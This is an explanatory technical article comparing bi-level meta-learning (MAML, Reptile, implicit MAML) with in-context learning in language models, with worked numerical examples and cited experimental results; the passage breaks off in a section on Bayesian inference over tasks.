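# Learning a task from a few examples: bi-level meta-learning compared with prompting

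## Two ways to learn a task from a few examples

Few-shot learning is the part of machine learning concerned with learning new tasks from only a handful of examples. Ordinary training takes thousands of examples or more, but there are two main ways to learn from fewer. The first is to prepare a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that a few small corrections fit them to the new task. The best-known method of this kind is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). The second is to leave the weights unchanged and put the examples in the model's input, as people do when they show a chatbot a few samples of what they want.

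Take an office that sorts incoming messages into two trays, "now" and "later", by a house rule that nobody has written down. A model gets five messages that the staff have already sorted:

| Message | Tray |
|---|---|
| The printer on floor 3 is jammed again. | later |
| The auditor is asking for the March figures. | now |
| Could someone water the plants? | later |
| Our client in Leeds has not received her contract. | now |
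| I have moved the team lunch to Friday. | later |

The staff's rule, as it happens, is that a message goes in "now" when somebody outside the firm is waiting.

To learn this by changing weights, a program runs the five messages through a neural network, measures how far its answers are from the right trays, and works out for every weight whether raising or lowering it would shrink the error. Moving all the weights slightly in the helpful direction is one *gradient step*:

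θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the error on the five messages, ∇L is the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and α is the step size. After a few steps, the network has new weights and the program can discard the five messages. The network then receives a sixth message as its only input.

A language model can learn the task from a prompt. Someone pastes the five messages and their trays above the sixth message and asks the model to continue the text. Most language models are *transformers*, networks that cut text into short pieces called tokens and pass them through a stack of layers. In each layer, the computation at one token can use information from the tokens before it. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*, and the intermediate numbers it produces are *activations*. A forward pass does not change the weights, so anything the model has learned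 about the trays exists only in the activations and is lost if the next prompt omits the five messages.

### Where the missing information comes from

The five messages also fit a different rule, that anything about a document goes in "now". The two rules would sort a sixth message, "A courier is waiting at the front door", differently, but the first five don't show which rule is right. A person would probably guess the staff's rule, or something near it, from having worked in offices.

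An untrained network has no such background, and a few examples are far too few to determine its weights. In a linear model with a million weights, five examples give five equations in a million unknowns, so the weights can move in at least 999,995 independent directions without changing any of the five answers. Real networks are not linear, but they too have far more weights than five examples can determine, and usually more than a million. The GPT-3 models described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) range from 125 million weights to 175 billion. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls the estimation of separate parameters from a single observation ill-posed unless the modeller adds structure, such as smoothness or a representation shared with other cases. A neural network gets that structure partly from its design and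 mostly from earlier training.

An experiment on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, shows how much earlier training can contribute. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) gave each method one drawing of each of five characters that had not appeared in training, then tested how well it sorted further drawings among the five. Guessing scores 20%. Comparing the drawings' raw pixels scored 41.7%, and comparing features from a network trained in the ordinary way to classify other characters scored 80.0%. Their own method, which was trained on a series of small sorting problems, scored 98.1%. All three methods used five example drawings, and the last two used the same kind of image network, so nearly all of the difference comes from earlier training.

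Gradient steps on the five drawings raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy only from 80.0% to 86.0% at best. Vinyals and colleagues describe "massive overfitting", meaning that the network fitted the particular drawings more than the characters. Text models have a similar difficulty. *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a pretrained language model did better on new tasks than one trained from scratch, but still generalised poorly when the new task came with very few examples.

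### Tasks and collections of tasks

A *task* is one learning problem with its own inputs, outputs and correct answers. Vettoruzzo and colleagues define it formally as a probability distribution over inputs, a distribution over outputs given each input, and a loss function that scores errors. Sorting the office's messages is one task, and sorting another office's messages by a different rule is a second.

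A model learns a task from a *support set* of labelled examples and is tested on a *query set* of separate examples, such as the courier message. An *N-way K-shot* classification task has N classes and K labelled examples of each, so its support set has N × K examples. The Omniglot test above was 5-way 1-shot. The office task is 2-way, but it has no single K because one tray has two messages and the other has three.

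*Meta-training* is training across many tasks with the aim of learning new ones from few examples. It treats whole tasks much as ordinary training treats single examples. The tasks come from a *task distribution*, the collection of possible tasks together with how often each occurs, and the usual theory assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution. An *out-of-distribution task* is unlike those the model trained on, so it breaks this assumption. A model trained on office mail from a hundred firms might well manage mail from another firm but fail on a hospital's referral letters. What a model has learned about learning can also fit its training tasks too closely to help with new ones, which Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) call "meta-overfitting" in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*. They add that this is relatively common when there are few training tasks.

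### From learning to learn to GPT-3

Both approaches descend from an older idea called learning to learn, that a machine might improve how it learns as well as how it performs on a given problem. Hospedales and colleagues trace the idea in the literature to 1987. That year, in his Munich diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, Schmidhuber proposed programs that evolve by variation and selection, and whose method of evolution can also evolve. In the early 1990s, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took a more mathematical approach in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*. They treated the rule by which a network changes its connections as a function with adjustable parameters, and searched for good parameters using gradient descent or genetic algorithms.

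In these schemes, learning a task still meant making a lasting change to the machine. The alternative, learning without such a change, also dates from about 1990. In his history of the field, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) quotes his 1990 remark that a network able to predict another network perfectly would have to model the other's weight changes in its own "flow of activation".

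Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) presented a working version on a non-trivial family of functions in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*. They used a recurrent network, which reads its inputs in sequence and carries signals forward from each step to the next. At every step the network received a new input together with the correct answer to the previous one, and the underlying function changed from sequence to sequence. After training, the weights stayed fixed, but the network could still learn a new quadratic function of two variables from about 30 examples. A network trained on the sixteen possible Boolean functions of two inputs (AND, OR and so on) learned to represent each one as a four-digit binary code in its memory cells. Another, trained on a family of functions with three continuous parameters, kept three continuous values there. Both networks therefore held the task in their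 activations, though the Boolean network was doing something closer to looking up a known function than to learning a new one.

Larger systems of this type, now called *black-box meta-learners*, appeared in 2016. They read the support set as input and produce predictions with no gradient step. Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, attached an external memory to a network and trained it on 100,000 short Omniglot episodes. They reshuffled the characters' labels for each episode, so storing the labels in the weights was not useful and the network had to hold them in memory. Given five new characters, it named 82.8% correctly on their second appearance and 98.1% on their tenth. A plain network without memory stayed near 20%. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, applied the same approach to reinforcement learning, where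 a system learns from rewards. Slow training encoded a learning algorithm in the weights, and the activations kept track of the current problem.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced MAML in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. With MAML, the model again learns each task by updating its weights with ordinary gradient steps, and it needs no memory or special architecture. MAML trains only the weights from which those steps start, so that the model becomes, in their phrase, "easy to fine-tune".

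GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, with no designed tasks and no division into support and query sets. Brown and colleagues nonetheless found that it could do many language tasks from *demonstrations*, which are input-output examples placed in the prompt. They typically used 10 to 100, as many as the model's 2,048-token window could hold, and named this *in-context learning*. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. A few sample questions cannot teach a model the answers to unrelated ones, so most of that score must reflect what the model already knew. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it met in training.

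### Fine-tuning, bi-level meta-learning and in-context learning

People often confuse these three methods because they have related origins. *Fine-tuning* updates a pretrained model's weights by gradient descent on examples of a new task. Someone using MAML on a new task does the same, so an observer who saw only the five messages and the gradient steps could not tell the two apart.

Fine-tuning and bi-level meta-learning differ in how the starting weights are trained. Pretraining for fine-tuning reduces error on the pretraining data, and any ease of later adaptation is a by-product. Bi-level meta-learning trains the starting weights for adaptation. Across many tasks, an *inner loop* learns each task from its support set, and an *outer loop* adjusts the starting weights according to how well the adapted model performs on the query set. The name comes from *bi-level optimisation*, in which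 one optimisation problem contains another. In-context learning takes no gradient steps on the examples, regardless of how the model was trained.

| Approach | What earlier training reduces | What the five examples change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Error on the pretraining data | Weights |
| Bi-level meta-learning | Query error after learning from the support set | Weights |
| In-context learning in an ordinary language model | Error in predicting the next token | Activations |
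| Black-box meta-learning | Query error with the support set in the input | Activations |

The last row shows that learning from a prompt can be combined with deliberate meta-training. *In-context tuning* trains a language model on many tasks to predict answers from demonstrations.

Whether an ordinary language model counts as a meta-learner depends partly on how the term is defined, though the practical differences in the table hold under any definition. Brown and colleagues apply the term to GPT-3, treating pretraining as the outer loop and the forward pass over a prompt as the inner loop. Hospedales and colleagues reserve it for systems with an explicit objective for learning itself, and next-token prediction is not, or at least not obviously, such an objective. Schmidhuber is stricter and requires a learning algorithm that can rewrite itself. MAML seems to fall short of that standard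 because its gradient rule is fixed.

### What to compare

The obvious measure is the number of examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Methods have to be compared across a range of example counts, because their ranking can change. Duan and colleagues tested their recurrent learner on small random decision problems against algorithms designed by people for such problems. With 10 episodes of experience per problem, it collected more reward than the best of them, 156.2 against 150.2. With 100 episodes it collected less, 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. Counting examples also leaves out earlier training. Santoro's network learned a character from a drawing or two, but only after 100,000 practice episodes, and GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

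Unlike a score, a guarantee is a proof that a method's error stays within some bound, or that its output matches a known procedure, for every task that meets certain conditions. Its usefulness depends largely on those conditions. Yao and colleagues, for example, prove that explicit changes to parameters and implicit adaptation inside a model can both amount to kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method that predicts from similarity to known examples. Their proof assumes squared error, a linear output stage and fixed features, and a large language model in use satisfies few such assumptions exactly.

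Performance on unfamiliar tasks is the hardest thing to measure. Vinyals and colleagues tested their Omniglot-trained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Given one example of each of the ten digits, it classified them with 72% accuracy, compared with 93.8% on new Omniglot characters with twenty classes. Fewer classes should have made the digits easier, so the drop presumably comes from the change of material. Researchers can at least tell which tasks are new to an image model if they have a list of its training characters. GPT-3's training text came largely from the web, so Brown and colleagues had to invent tasks that the web was unlikely to contain and search the training data for copies of their test questions.

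## How bi-level meta-learning trains weights to adapt

MAML learns a new task by the same gradient steps as fine-tuning, so any advantage must come from its initial weights.

For task i, let Sᵢ(θ) be the error on the support set when the weights are θ, and Qᵢ(θ) the error on the query set. One gradient step on the support set gives the adapted weights θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Sᵢ(θ).

The MAML objective, as Finn and colleagues define it, is the query error at the adapted weights, added up over tasks from the task distribution:

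F(θ) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(θᵢ′) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(θ − α ∇Sᵢ(θ))

*Joint training*, the ordinary way to train one model on many tasks, would minimise Σᵢ Qᵢ(θ), the error before any adaptation.

Suppose a developer has sorted mail from a hundred firms, each with its own house rule. One round of MAML goes like this:

1. Draw a few firms at random. From each, take five sorted messages as the support set and some others as the query set.
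2. For each firm, copy the shared weights θ and take a gradient step on that firm's support set.
3. Run the firm's query messages through its adapted copy and measure the error.
4. Work out how the total query error would change if the shared weights θ were slightly different, and move θ a small distance (with its own step size, β) in the direction that lowers the error.

The program then discards the adapted copies and draws other firms. Step 2 is the inner loop, and steps 3 and 4 belong to the outer loop.

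The query messages have to differ from the support messages, or the outer loop would favour weights that quickly memorise five messages. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) reports this effect on Omniglot with a simplified version of MAML. With both loops drawing examples from the same pool, accuracy held up for four inner steps and dropped from the fifth, when the outer loop began to reuse examples on which the model had just trained. Accuracy did not drop this way when the outer loop had a separate pool.

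### Differentiating through a gradient step

Step 4 is the hard one. Moving θ affects the adapted weights in two ways: it shifts the point from which the inner step starts, and it changes the slope at that point, which changes the step itself. The chain rule gives both effects:

∇F(θ) = Σᵢ (I − α Hᵢ) ∇Qᵢ(θᵢ′)

This is the *meta-gradient*. The identity matrix I accounts for the shifted starting point, and Hᵢ accounts for the changed slope. Hᵢ is the *Hessian* of the support error at θ, a square table of second derivatives that shows how fast each weight's slope changes as any weight moves.

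For a network with a million weights the Hessian has a trillion entries, so nobody builds it. The formula only uses the Hessian multiplied by one vector, g = ∇Qᵢ(θᵢ′). A program can compute that product by taking the dot product of ∇Sᵢ(θ) with g, holding g constant, and differentiating the result with respect to θ. This takes an extra backward pass through the network.

With K inner steps there is one such factor per step. For a single task, the meta-gradient is

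(I − αH₀)(I − αH₁) … (I − αH_K₋₁) ∇Q(θ_K)

where H_k is the Hessian after k steps and θ_K the weights after the last one. The program multiplies from right to left, so it goes back through the inner loop from the last step to the first, and for this it needs a record of every step.

### An example with two tasks

A model with a single weight θ is enough to show what the second derivatives contribute. Task A has the loss 0.5·θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. Task B has the loss 0.5·4·(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1 and has four times the curvature. The inner step size is 0.2, and each task uses the same loss for support and query to keep the arithmetic short.

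For a loss of the form 0.5·a·(θ − c)², a gradient step multiplies the distance between θ and its best value c by 1 − αa. That factor is 0.8 for task A and 0.2 for task B, so one step removes a fifth of the distance on A and four fifths on B.

Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses before adaptation. The slope of that sum is θ + 4(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 0.8. Full MAML minimises the sum of the losses after the adaptation step, which is 0.32·θ² + 0.08·(θ − 1)². Its slope is 0.64·θ + 0.16·(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 0.2. *First-order MAML* leaves the Hessian out of the meta-gradient and adds the slopes at the adapted weights, which are 0.8·θ for A and 0.8·(θ − 1) for B. They sum to zero at θ = 0.5.

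| Method | Starting weight | Summed loss before the step | Summed loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| First-order MAML | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| Full MAML | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.064 |

Joint training settles near task B because the loss on B is steep, so errors there add more to the total. That steepness also makes the errors easy to correct, since one gradient step removes most of the distance. The model adapts slowly to task A, so full MAML starts close to A and relies on the gradient step to move toward B. Before adaptation, MAML's loss is more than three times that of joint training, so a developer who compared the two models at that point would choose the wrong one.

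If both tasks had the same curvature, all three methods would pick 0.5 and MAML would gain nothing. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, proved a similar result for linear regression with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, where gradient descent converges slowly on the hard ones. For MAML to beat joint training by much, the tasks must differ in hardness, and the best solutions to the hard tasks must be close together and far from the centre of the solutions to the easy ones.

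The outer loop can do more in networks with hidden layers, because it can shape the hidden features as well as the initial predictions. Nichol and colleagues trained a small network on sine waves of random height and phase. The waves average to zero over all phases, so joint training can do no better than predict a flat line at zero. The meta-trained networks also predicted roughly a flat line at first, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, they followed it closely. Many weight settings produce a flat line, but only some have hidden features from which a few steps lead to a sine wave, and the joint training objective does not favor those settings.

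### First-order MAML and Reptile

First-order MAML replaces every factor (I − αH) with I. It still takes the inner steps and computes the query gradient at the adapted weights, but it applies that gradient directly to θ. In the example, this drops the factors of 0.8 for task A and 0.2 for task B, which gives task B too much influence and puts the starting weights halfway between the two tasks.

On MiniImagenet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Finn and colleagues found first-order MAML almost as accurate as the full method, with network computation about 33% faster. They suggest this is partly because networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) are almost linear over short distances, so most second derivatives may be close to zero. The approximation seems to reduce accuracy more on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, where Nichol and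 colleagues list 89.4% for the first-order version and 95.8% for full MAML. The size of that gap is doubtful, though, because Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018), in *How to train your MAML*, got only 91.3% when they ran full MAML on the same test, and they note that others also had trouble reproducing the result.

*Reptile*, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, is simpler still. It takes k gradient steps on a task, arrives at weights θ̃, and moves the start part of the way towards them:

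θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ)

Reptile needs no query set and no derivative of the inner loop. With k = 1 it is equivalent to joint training, so it settles at 0.8 in the two-task example. It settles at 0.73 with two inner steps and at 0.60 with five, and with more steps it approaches 0.5, the midpoint between the two solutions. This fits an informal argument by Nichol and colleagues that Reptile moves toward weights that are close to the solutions of all the tasks. Reptile cannot take into account that the weights can safely be further from task B's solution.

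Their more careful argument applies when the inner steps are small. They show that the average update of each of the three methods is then a sum of two parts. The first part moves towards the joint-training solution. The second increases the dot product between gradients from different batches of the same task. When that dot product is positive, a step that lowers the error on one batch also lowers it on the other. In the office example, a step on the five sorted messages would also help with the sixth. The second part's weight relative to the first is in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 for full MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile, and it grows with the step size and the number of steps.

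Ordinary gradient descent also takes several steps in a row on related batches, so it contains some of the second part. Nichol and colleagues think this partly explains why fine-tuning works as well as it does, and they expect joint training followed by fine-tuning to remain a strong alternative to meta-learning.

Developers still use first-order estimates where differentiating through the inner loop is too unstable. For instance, *ForeSplat* (2026) trains a network to output a 3D scene model that is then optimised further. It averages first-order gradients from several points along this inner optimisation.

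### Implicit MAML

Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, keep the second derivatives but avoid going back through the inner steps. Their inner loop minimises the support error plus a penalty for moving away from the start:

φ* = the φ that minimises S(φ) + (λ/2)‖φ − θ‖²

At the minimum the slope is zero, so ∇S(φ*) + λ(φ* − θ) = 0. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ and rearranging gives the rate at which the adapted weights change with the start:

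dφ*/dθ = (I + H/λ)⁻¹

where H is the Hessian of the support error at φ*. The meta-gradient is therefore (I + H/λ)⁻¹ ∇Q(φ*). It depends only on where the inner loop ends, so the inner loop can be as long as necessary and can use any optimiser. In the two-task example with λ = 1, the inner loop removes half the distance on task A and four fifths on task B, and the best start is 0.39.

Inverting the matrix I + H/λ directly is infeasible for a large network, so implicit MAML uses the conjugate gradient method to solve (I + H/λ)g = ∇Q(φ*) for g. This method improves an approximate answer step by step and needs only products of the Hessian H with a vector. Five steps were enough in the Omniglot tests. Implicit MAML's memory use stays the same however long the inner loop runs.

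The formula is exact only at a true minimum of the inner problem. A few gradient steps may stop well short of one, and on a non-convex loss the inner loop can stall at a saddle point, where the slope is zero although the error falls in some direction. The matrix I + H/λ may then have no inverse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) address this in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* with PROBE, a method that perturbs the inner weights so that they can leave saddle points and adds a small multiple of the identity to the Hessian so that the equation has a solution. In a toy problem, four earlier methods converged to points where the inner slope was zero but the inner loss was not minimized, while PROBE found the true solution. PROBE also outperformed existing methods on a meta-learning task.

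### A closer estimate with fewer sequential steps

Another 2026 method returns to MAML's product of factors, one for each inner step. A common shortcut is to keep the factors for the last L steps and replace the earlier ones with I. Zhang, Mountain and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*, multiply the product out:

I − α(H₀ + H₁ + …) + α²(H₀H₁ + H₀H₂ + …) − …

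BinomMAML keeps all terms up to αᴸ. Even with L = 1, it uses the Hessian from every inner step. A GPU can compute the Hessian products within each stage in parallel, and the program can free the memory for each product as soon as its computation finishes.

The gain is clearest in the worst-case error of the estimate. With five inner steps, and α times the largest curvature equal to 0.25, the most general error bounds are 2.05 times the length of the query gradient for first-order MAML, 1.80 times for the shortcut with L = 1, and 0.80 times for BinomMAML with L = 1. With L = 2, the shortcut's bound falls to 1.49 and BinomMAML's to 0.18.

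The gain in accuracy was smaller. After 20,000 training rounds on 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet, full MAML reached 46.5%, first-order MAML 44.6%, and BinomMAML 45.5% with L = 1 and 46.2% with L = 2. The margins of error are about 0.9 points, so any single comparison is weak evidence, but BinomMAML beat first-order MAML by an average of 1.3 points across all the 1-shot tests and by only 0.3 with five examples per class. Implicit MAML did worse than BinomMAML throughout these tests, which deliberately ended training early to show the effect of poor estimates.

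### Memory, time and unstable training

Full MAML must record every inner step, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. When Rajeswaran and colleagues tested it on a small four-layer image network, it filled a 12 GB graphics card at about 16 inner steps. Training time also grows with the number of steps. Antoniou and colleagues measured 294 milliseconds per training round with one inner step and 1,028 with five.

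Each step takes far more time and memory with language models. *GradMem* (2026) describes a system that uses gradient descent to store a text in a few memory vectors, and training the system requires differentiating through that process. For GPT-2, which is small by current standards, the backward pass took about a second and 60 GB of memory with one inner step and texts of 1,024 tokens. A special implementation of the attention layers cut this to about 0.6 seconds and 30 GB. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) describes another way to reduce memory use without approximating the meta-gradient, which is to reorganise how the software computes the products with the Hessian.

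Long inner loops can cause problems even with enough memory. In the two-task example, moving the starting weight by 1 changes the adapted weight after ten inner steps by only 0.11 on task A and a ten-millionth on task B. This leaves the outer loop with almost nothing to learn from. If the inner step size is above 0.5, however, each step on task B overshoots by more than the distance it had to cover, and both the error and the meta-gradient grow with each step.

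Real networks show both problems. In one setting tested by Antoniou and colleagues, two of three training runs with the original MAML became erratic, though the runs differed only in their random seeds. They attribute this to the repeated passes through the same layers, which multiply the gradient by the same weights many times. One of their remedies is to measure the query error after every inner step instead of only the last, so that each step gets a direct signal. Another is to train with first-order gradients for the first 50 epochs before switching to second-order ones, and they saw no exploding or vanishing gradients in those runs. A third is to leara separate inner step size for each layer and each step. That change alone raised their accuracy on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot from 91.3% to 95.8%, so a badly chosen step size may explain much of MAML's apparent limitations.

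MAML-style training has had similar problems with language models. *MAML-en-LLM* (2024) reports spiky losses and extreme sensitivity to the learning rate and its schedule.

### Solving the training tasks without the support set

Even a stable run with an exact meta-gradient can produce a model that doesn't adapt. Suppose every message from the hundred firms carries the firm's letterhead. A large network could then memorise all hundred house rules, recognise the firm from the query message and apply the right rule. Its query error would be close to zero, and the five support messages would make no difference. It would have no memorised rule for a new firm, and training would have done little to prepare it to learn one.

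Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) call this the memorisation problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. When memorisation is complete, the model's prediction depends only on the query input and the trained weights, not on the support set. This is a special kind of meta-overfitting. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, the model may do well on new examples from its training tasks, and it fails only on new tasks.

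The standard image benchmarks avoid the problem by renumbering the classes in each task, much as Santoro and colleagues reshuffled their labels. Yin and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving every Omniglot character one permanent number. MAML then classified new characters with 7.8% accuracy in the 20-way 1-shot test, where guessing would score 5%.

Reshuffling labels isn't always possible. For example, a system that suggests prescriptions might treat each patient as a task and the patient's medical history as the support set. Nobody can randomly reassign drugs to symptoms, so the system may memorize its training patients and ignore a new patient's history.

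One remedy for memorisation is to penalise the information about the training tasks that is stored in the starting weights. The method treats the weights that the inner loop does not update as random, with a learned mean and spread, and the penalty grows as their distribution moves away from a standard normal distribution. Memorising many tasks takes more information than learning how to use a support set, so the penalty mainly discourages memorisation. On Omniglot, when each character kept the same label number in every task, the penalty raised accuracy from 7.8% to 83.3%.

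A low training error does not rule out memorisation. In one of their experiments, the models that memorised had lower training error than the models that adapted. A better check is the accuracy on training tasks before the inner loop runs. If it is already high, the model is probably not using the support set.

In that experiment, a network had to estimate how far an object in a picture had turned from its standard position. With only 50 objects in training, the network could memorise each one's standard position. MAML and a black-box meta-learner did poorly on new objects, with squared errors of 5.39 and 8.48, which the penalty reduced to 2.26 and 2.89. MAML still takes gradient steps on a new task's support set, and these may help even if training never relied on them. The black-box model can use a support set only in ways it learned in training, and it may have learned none if it could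 do the training tasks without one.

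## How a model learns from examples in its prompt

Training a black-box meta-learner, which takes the support set as input, means minimising a different objective from MAML's. Let the demonstrations be (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K), the query input x and its correct answer y. The *in-context objective* is then

C(θ) = average over tasks of −log p_θ(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x)

The quantity −log p is zero when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. With the same measure of error, the MAML objective is

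F(θ) = average over tasks of −log p_θ′(y | x), where θ′ = θ − α ∇S(θ)

In C the support set is part of the input, and in F it affects the prediction only through the adapted weights θ′.

MAML and training on C both use training across many tasks as the outer loop, but for C the inner loop is a forward pass. Ordinary backpropagation therefore gives the gradient of C, without differentiating through an inner optimisation or computing a Hessian. However, MAML's inner loop is gradient descent from the start of training, while an untrained network's forward pass learns nothing from demonstrations. Training on C therefore has to produce the learning procedure as well as the knowledge it draws on.

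### What ordinary pretraining optimises

Next-token prediction on ordinary text only occasionally matches the in-context objective. If a web page lists "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Kenya: Nairobi", the model's loss on "Nairobi" is −log p(answer | two demonstrations, query input), which is a term of C. Glossaries, price lists and exam papers supply similar terms by accident. But most tokens don't belong to any such pattern, and a model that has already learned Kenya's capital can predict "Nairobi" without using the earlier lines.

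Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, warn against treating training directly on C as equivalent to training on web text. A model trained directly on C sees only the family of tasks on which researchers will test it, always in the same layout of inputs and answers, so it may learn differently from a model trained on web text. In-context tuning partly closes this gap by training language models directly on C, and experiments with small models show which kinds of training data let a model learn from examples in its prompt without being trained directly on C.

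### One attention layer as one gradient step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of a learning procedure inside a forward pass. The procedure uses *attention*, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each token produces a key and a value, and the token making a prediction also produces a query. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a matching score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. Standard transformers first pass the scores through a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one. The paper's construction uses linear attention, which omits the softmax.

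In a simple example task, the answer is a fixed multiple of the input. The demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query input is 3. A linear model predicts w·x, with its weight w starting at 0. Its error is half the sum of the squared differences between predictions and answers. At w = 0, the gradient is −(2·1 + 4·2) = −10. A gradient descent step of size 0.2 moves the weight to 2, so the model predicts 6 for the query.

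For the attention layer, each demonstration is one token holding both x and y. The key is x, the value is the starting model's error w₀x − y, and the query vector is the new input, 3. The values are −2 and −4, so the layer computes

0.2·(−2·1·3 − 4·2·3) = −6

and a final read-out flips the sign to give 6. The two calculations differ only in when they multiply by 3:

| Demonstration | Gradient descent: change in w | Attention: contribution to the prediction |
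|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.2·2·1 = 0.4 | 0.2·2·1·3 = 1.2 |
| (2, 4) | 0.2·4·2 = 1.6 | 0.2·4·2·3 = 4.8 |
| Total | w = 2, so the prediction is 2·3 = 6 | 6 |

Gradient descent adds up the demonstrations to get the weight 2, then applies it to the query. The network never computes this weight, because attention applies each demonstration to the query before adding up the results. The transformer's own weights hold the starting value 0 and the step size 0.2, and they do not change while it processes the prompt. Training sets both values, much as the outer loop sets the starting point in MAML.

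The step size suits these inputs because 0.2 is 1/(1² + 2²). With demonstrations (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, the same layer would predict 24 instead of 6. Von Oswald and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they trained a linear attention layer on random regression tasks with ten demonstrations each, then tested it on inputs from a wider range. The layer's error rose steeply, and so did the error of real gradient descent with a step size tuned for the original range.

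That layer learned the construction through training rather than having it built in. After a simple rescaling, its trained weights matched the ones worked out by hand, and a layer with weights halfway between the two sets performed equally well.

Stacking K layers gives K gradient steps. Trained stacks generally did better than K plain steps, and were described well by a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps to correct for uneven curvature. The other main part of a transformer layer, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each token separately. When the MLP comes before the attention layer, the model can fit a linear function of learned features instead of the raw inputs. When fitting sine waves, this network behaved very much like a meta-learned network that takes one gradient step on its output layer only.

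In an ordinary prompt, each input x and its answer y are separate tokens. In a two-layer model trained on that format, the first layer appeared to copy each answer next to its input, and the second appeared to take a gradient step. The model's error matched that of one gradient step, not two.

### Do language models run gradient descent?

These results all come from small networks trained on regression. They show that a transformer can run gradient descent in its forward pass, but they don't establish whether language models do.

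Shen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They used the same demonstrations for both, and fine-tuned either the whole model or only the parts where earlier work suggested a hidden linear model might be. When they put eight demonstrations in ten different orders, the predictions from prompting varied much more than those from fine-tuning. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) correctly replies that gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order. But Shen and colleagues also tried stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a common optimiser, and prompting was still more sensitive to order than either.

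Their other evidence is weaker. Prompting and fine-tuning favoured different next tokens, but so did most pairs of fine-tuned models that differed only in learning rate and training time. The measure may therefore mainly reflect how much 200 passes over a few examples distort a model. They also point out that the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMA's size, unlike the real ones. However, the construction fixes only the product of those matrices, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. The experiments are fairly good evidence that prompting LLaMA does not amount to fine-tuning it, but they could not test every hidden model that a forward pass might be training.

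A newer argument avoids the question of which hidden model to look for. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding demonstrations to a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as changing the weights of its MLP. Let a be the attention output without the demonstrations, a + δ the output with them, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP. Then

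W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, if W, a and δ are single numbers, with W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 1, the left side is 9. The change ΔW is 1.5, so the right side is (3 + 1.5)·2, which is also 9.

The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network that learns nothing, so it cannot explain why demonstrations help. The network never computes ΔW, and ΔW differs for every query. Dherin and colleagues show that as the prompt grows one token at a time, the successive implicit weight changes have the form of gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written that way. Their stronger evidence comes from models trained on linear functions, where the implicit changes track those of real fine-tuning. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity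 to more realistic transformer blocks and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

### Bayesian inference over tasks

In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed that a language model treats its prompt as evidence about which task it is facing. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes their starting point as pretraining text that is a mixture of latent concepts, each producing its own kind of document. A model that predicts such text as well as possible must follow Bayes' rule:

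p(y | demonstrations, x) = Σₜ p(t | demonstrations) · p(y | x, t)

The sum runs over tasks t, and p(t | demonstrations) is the *posterior*, the probability of each task given the demonstrations.

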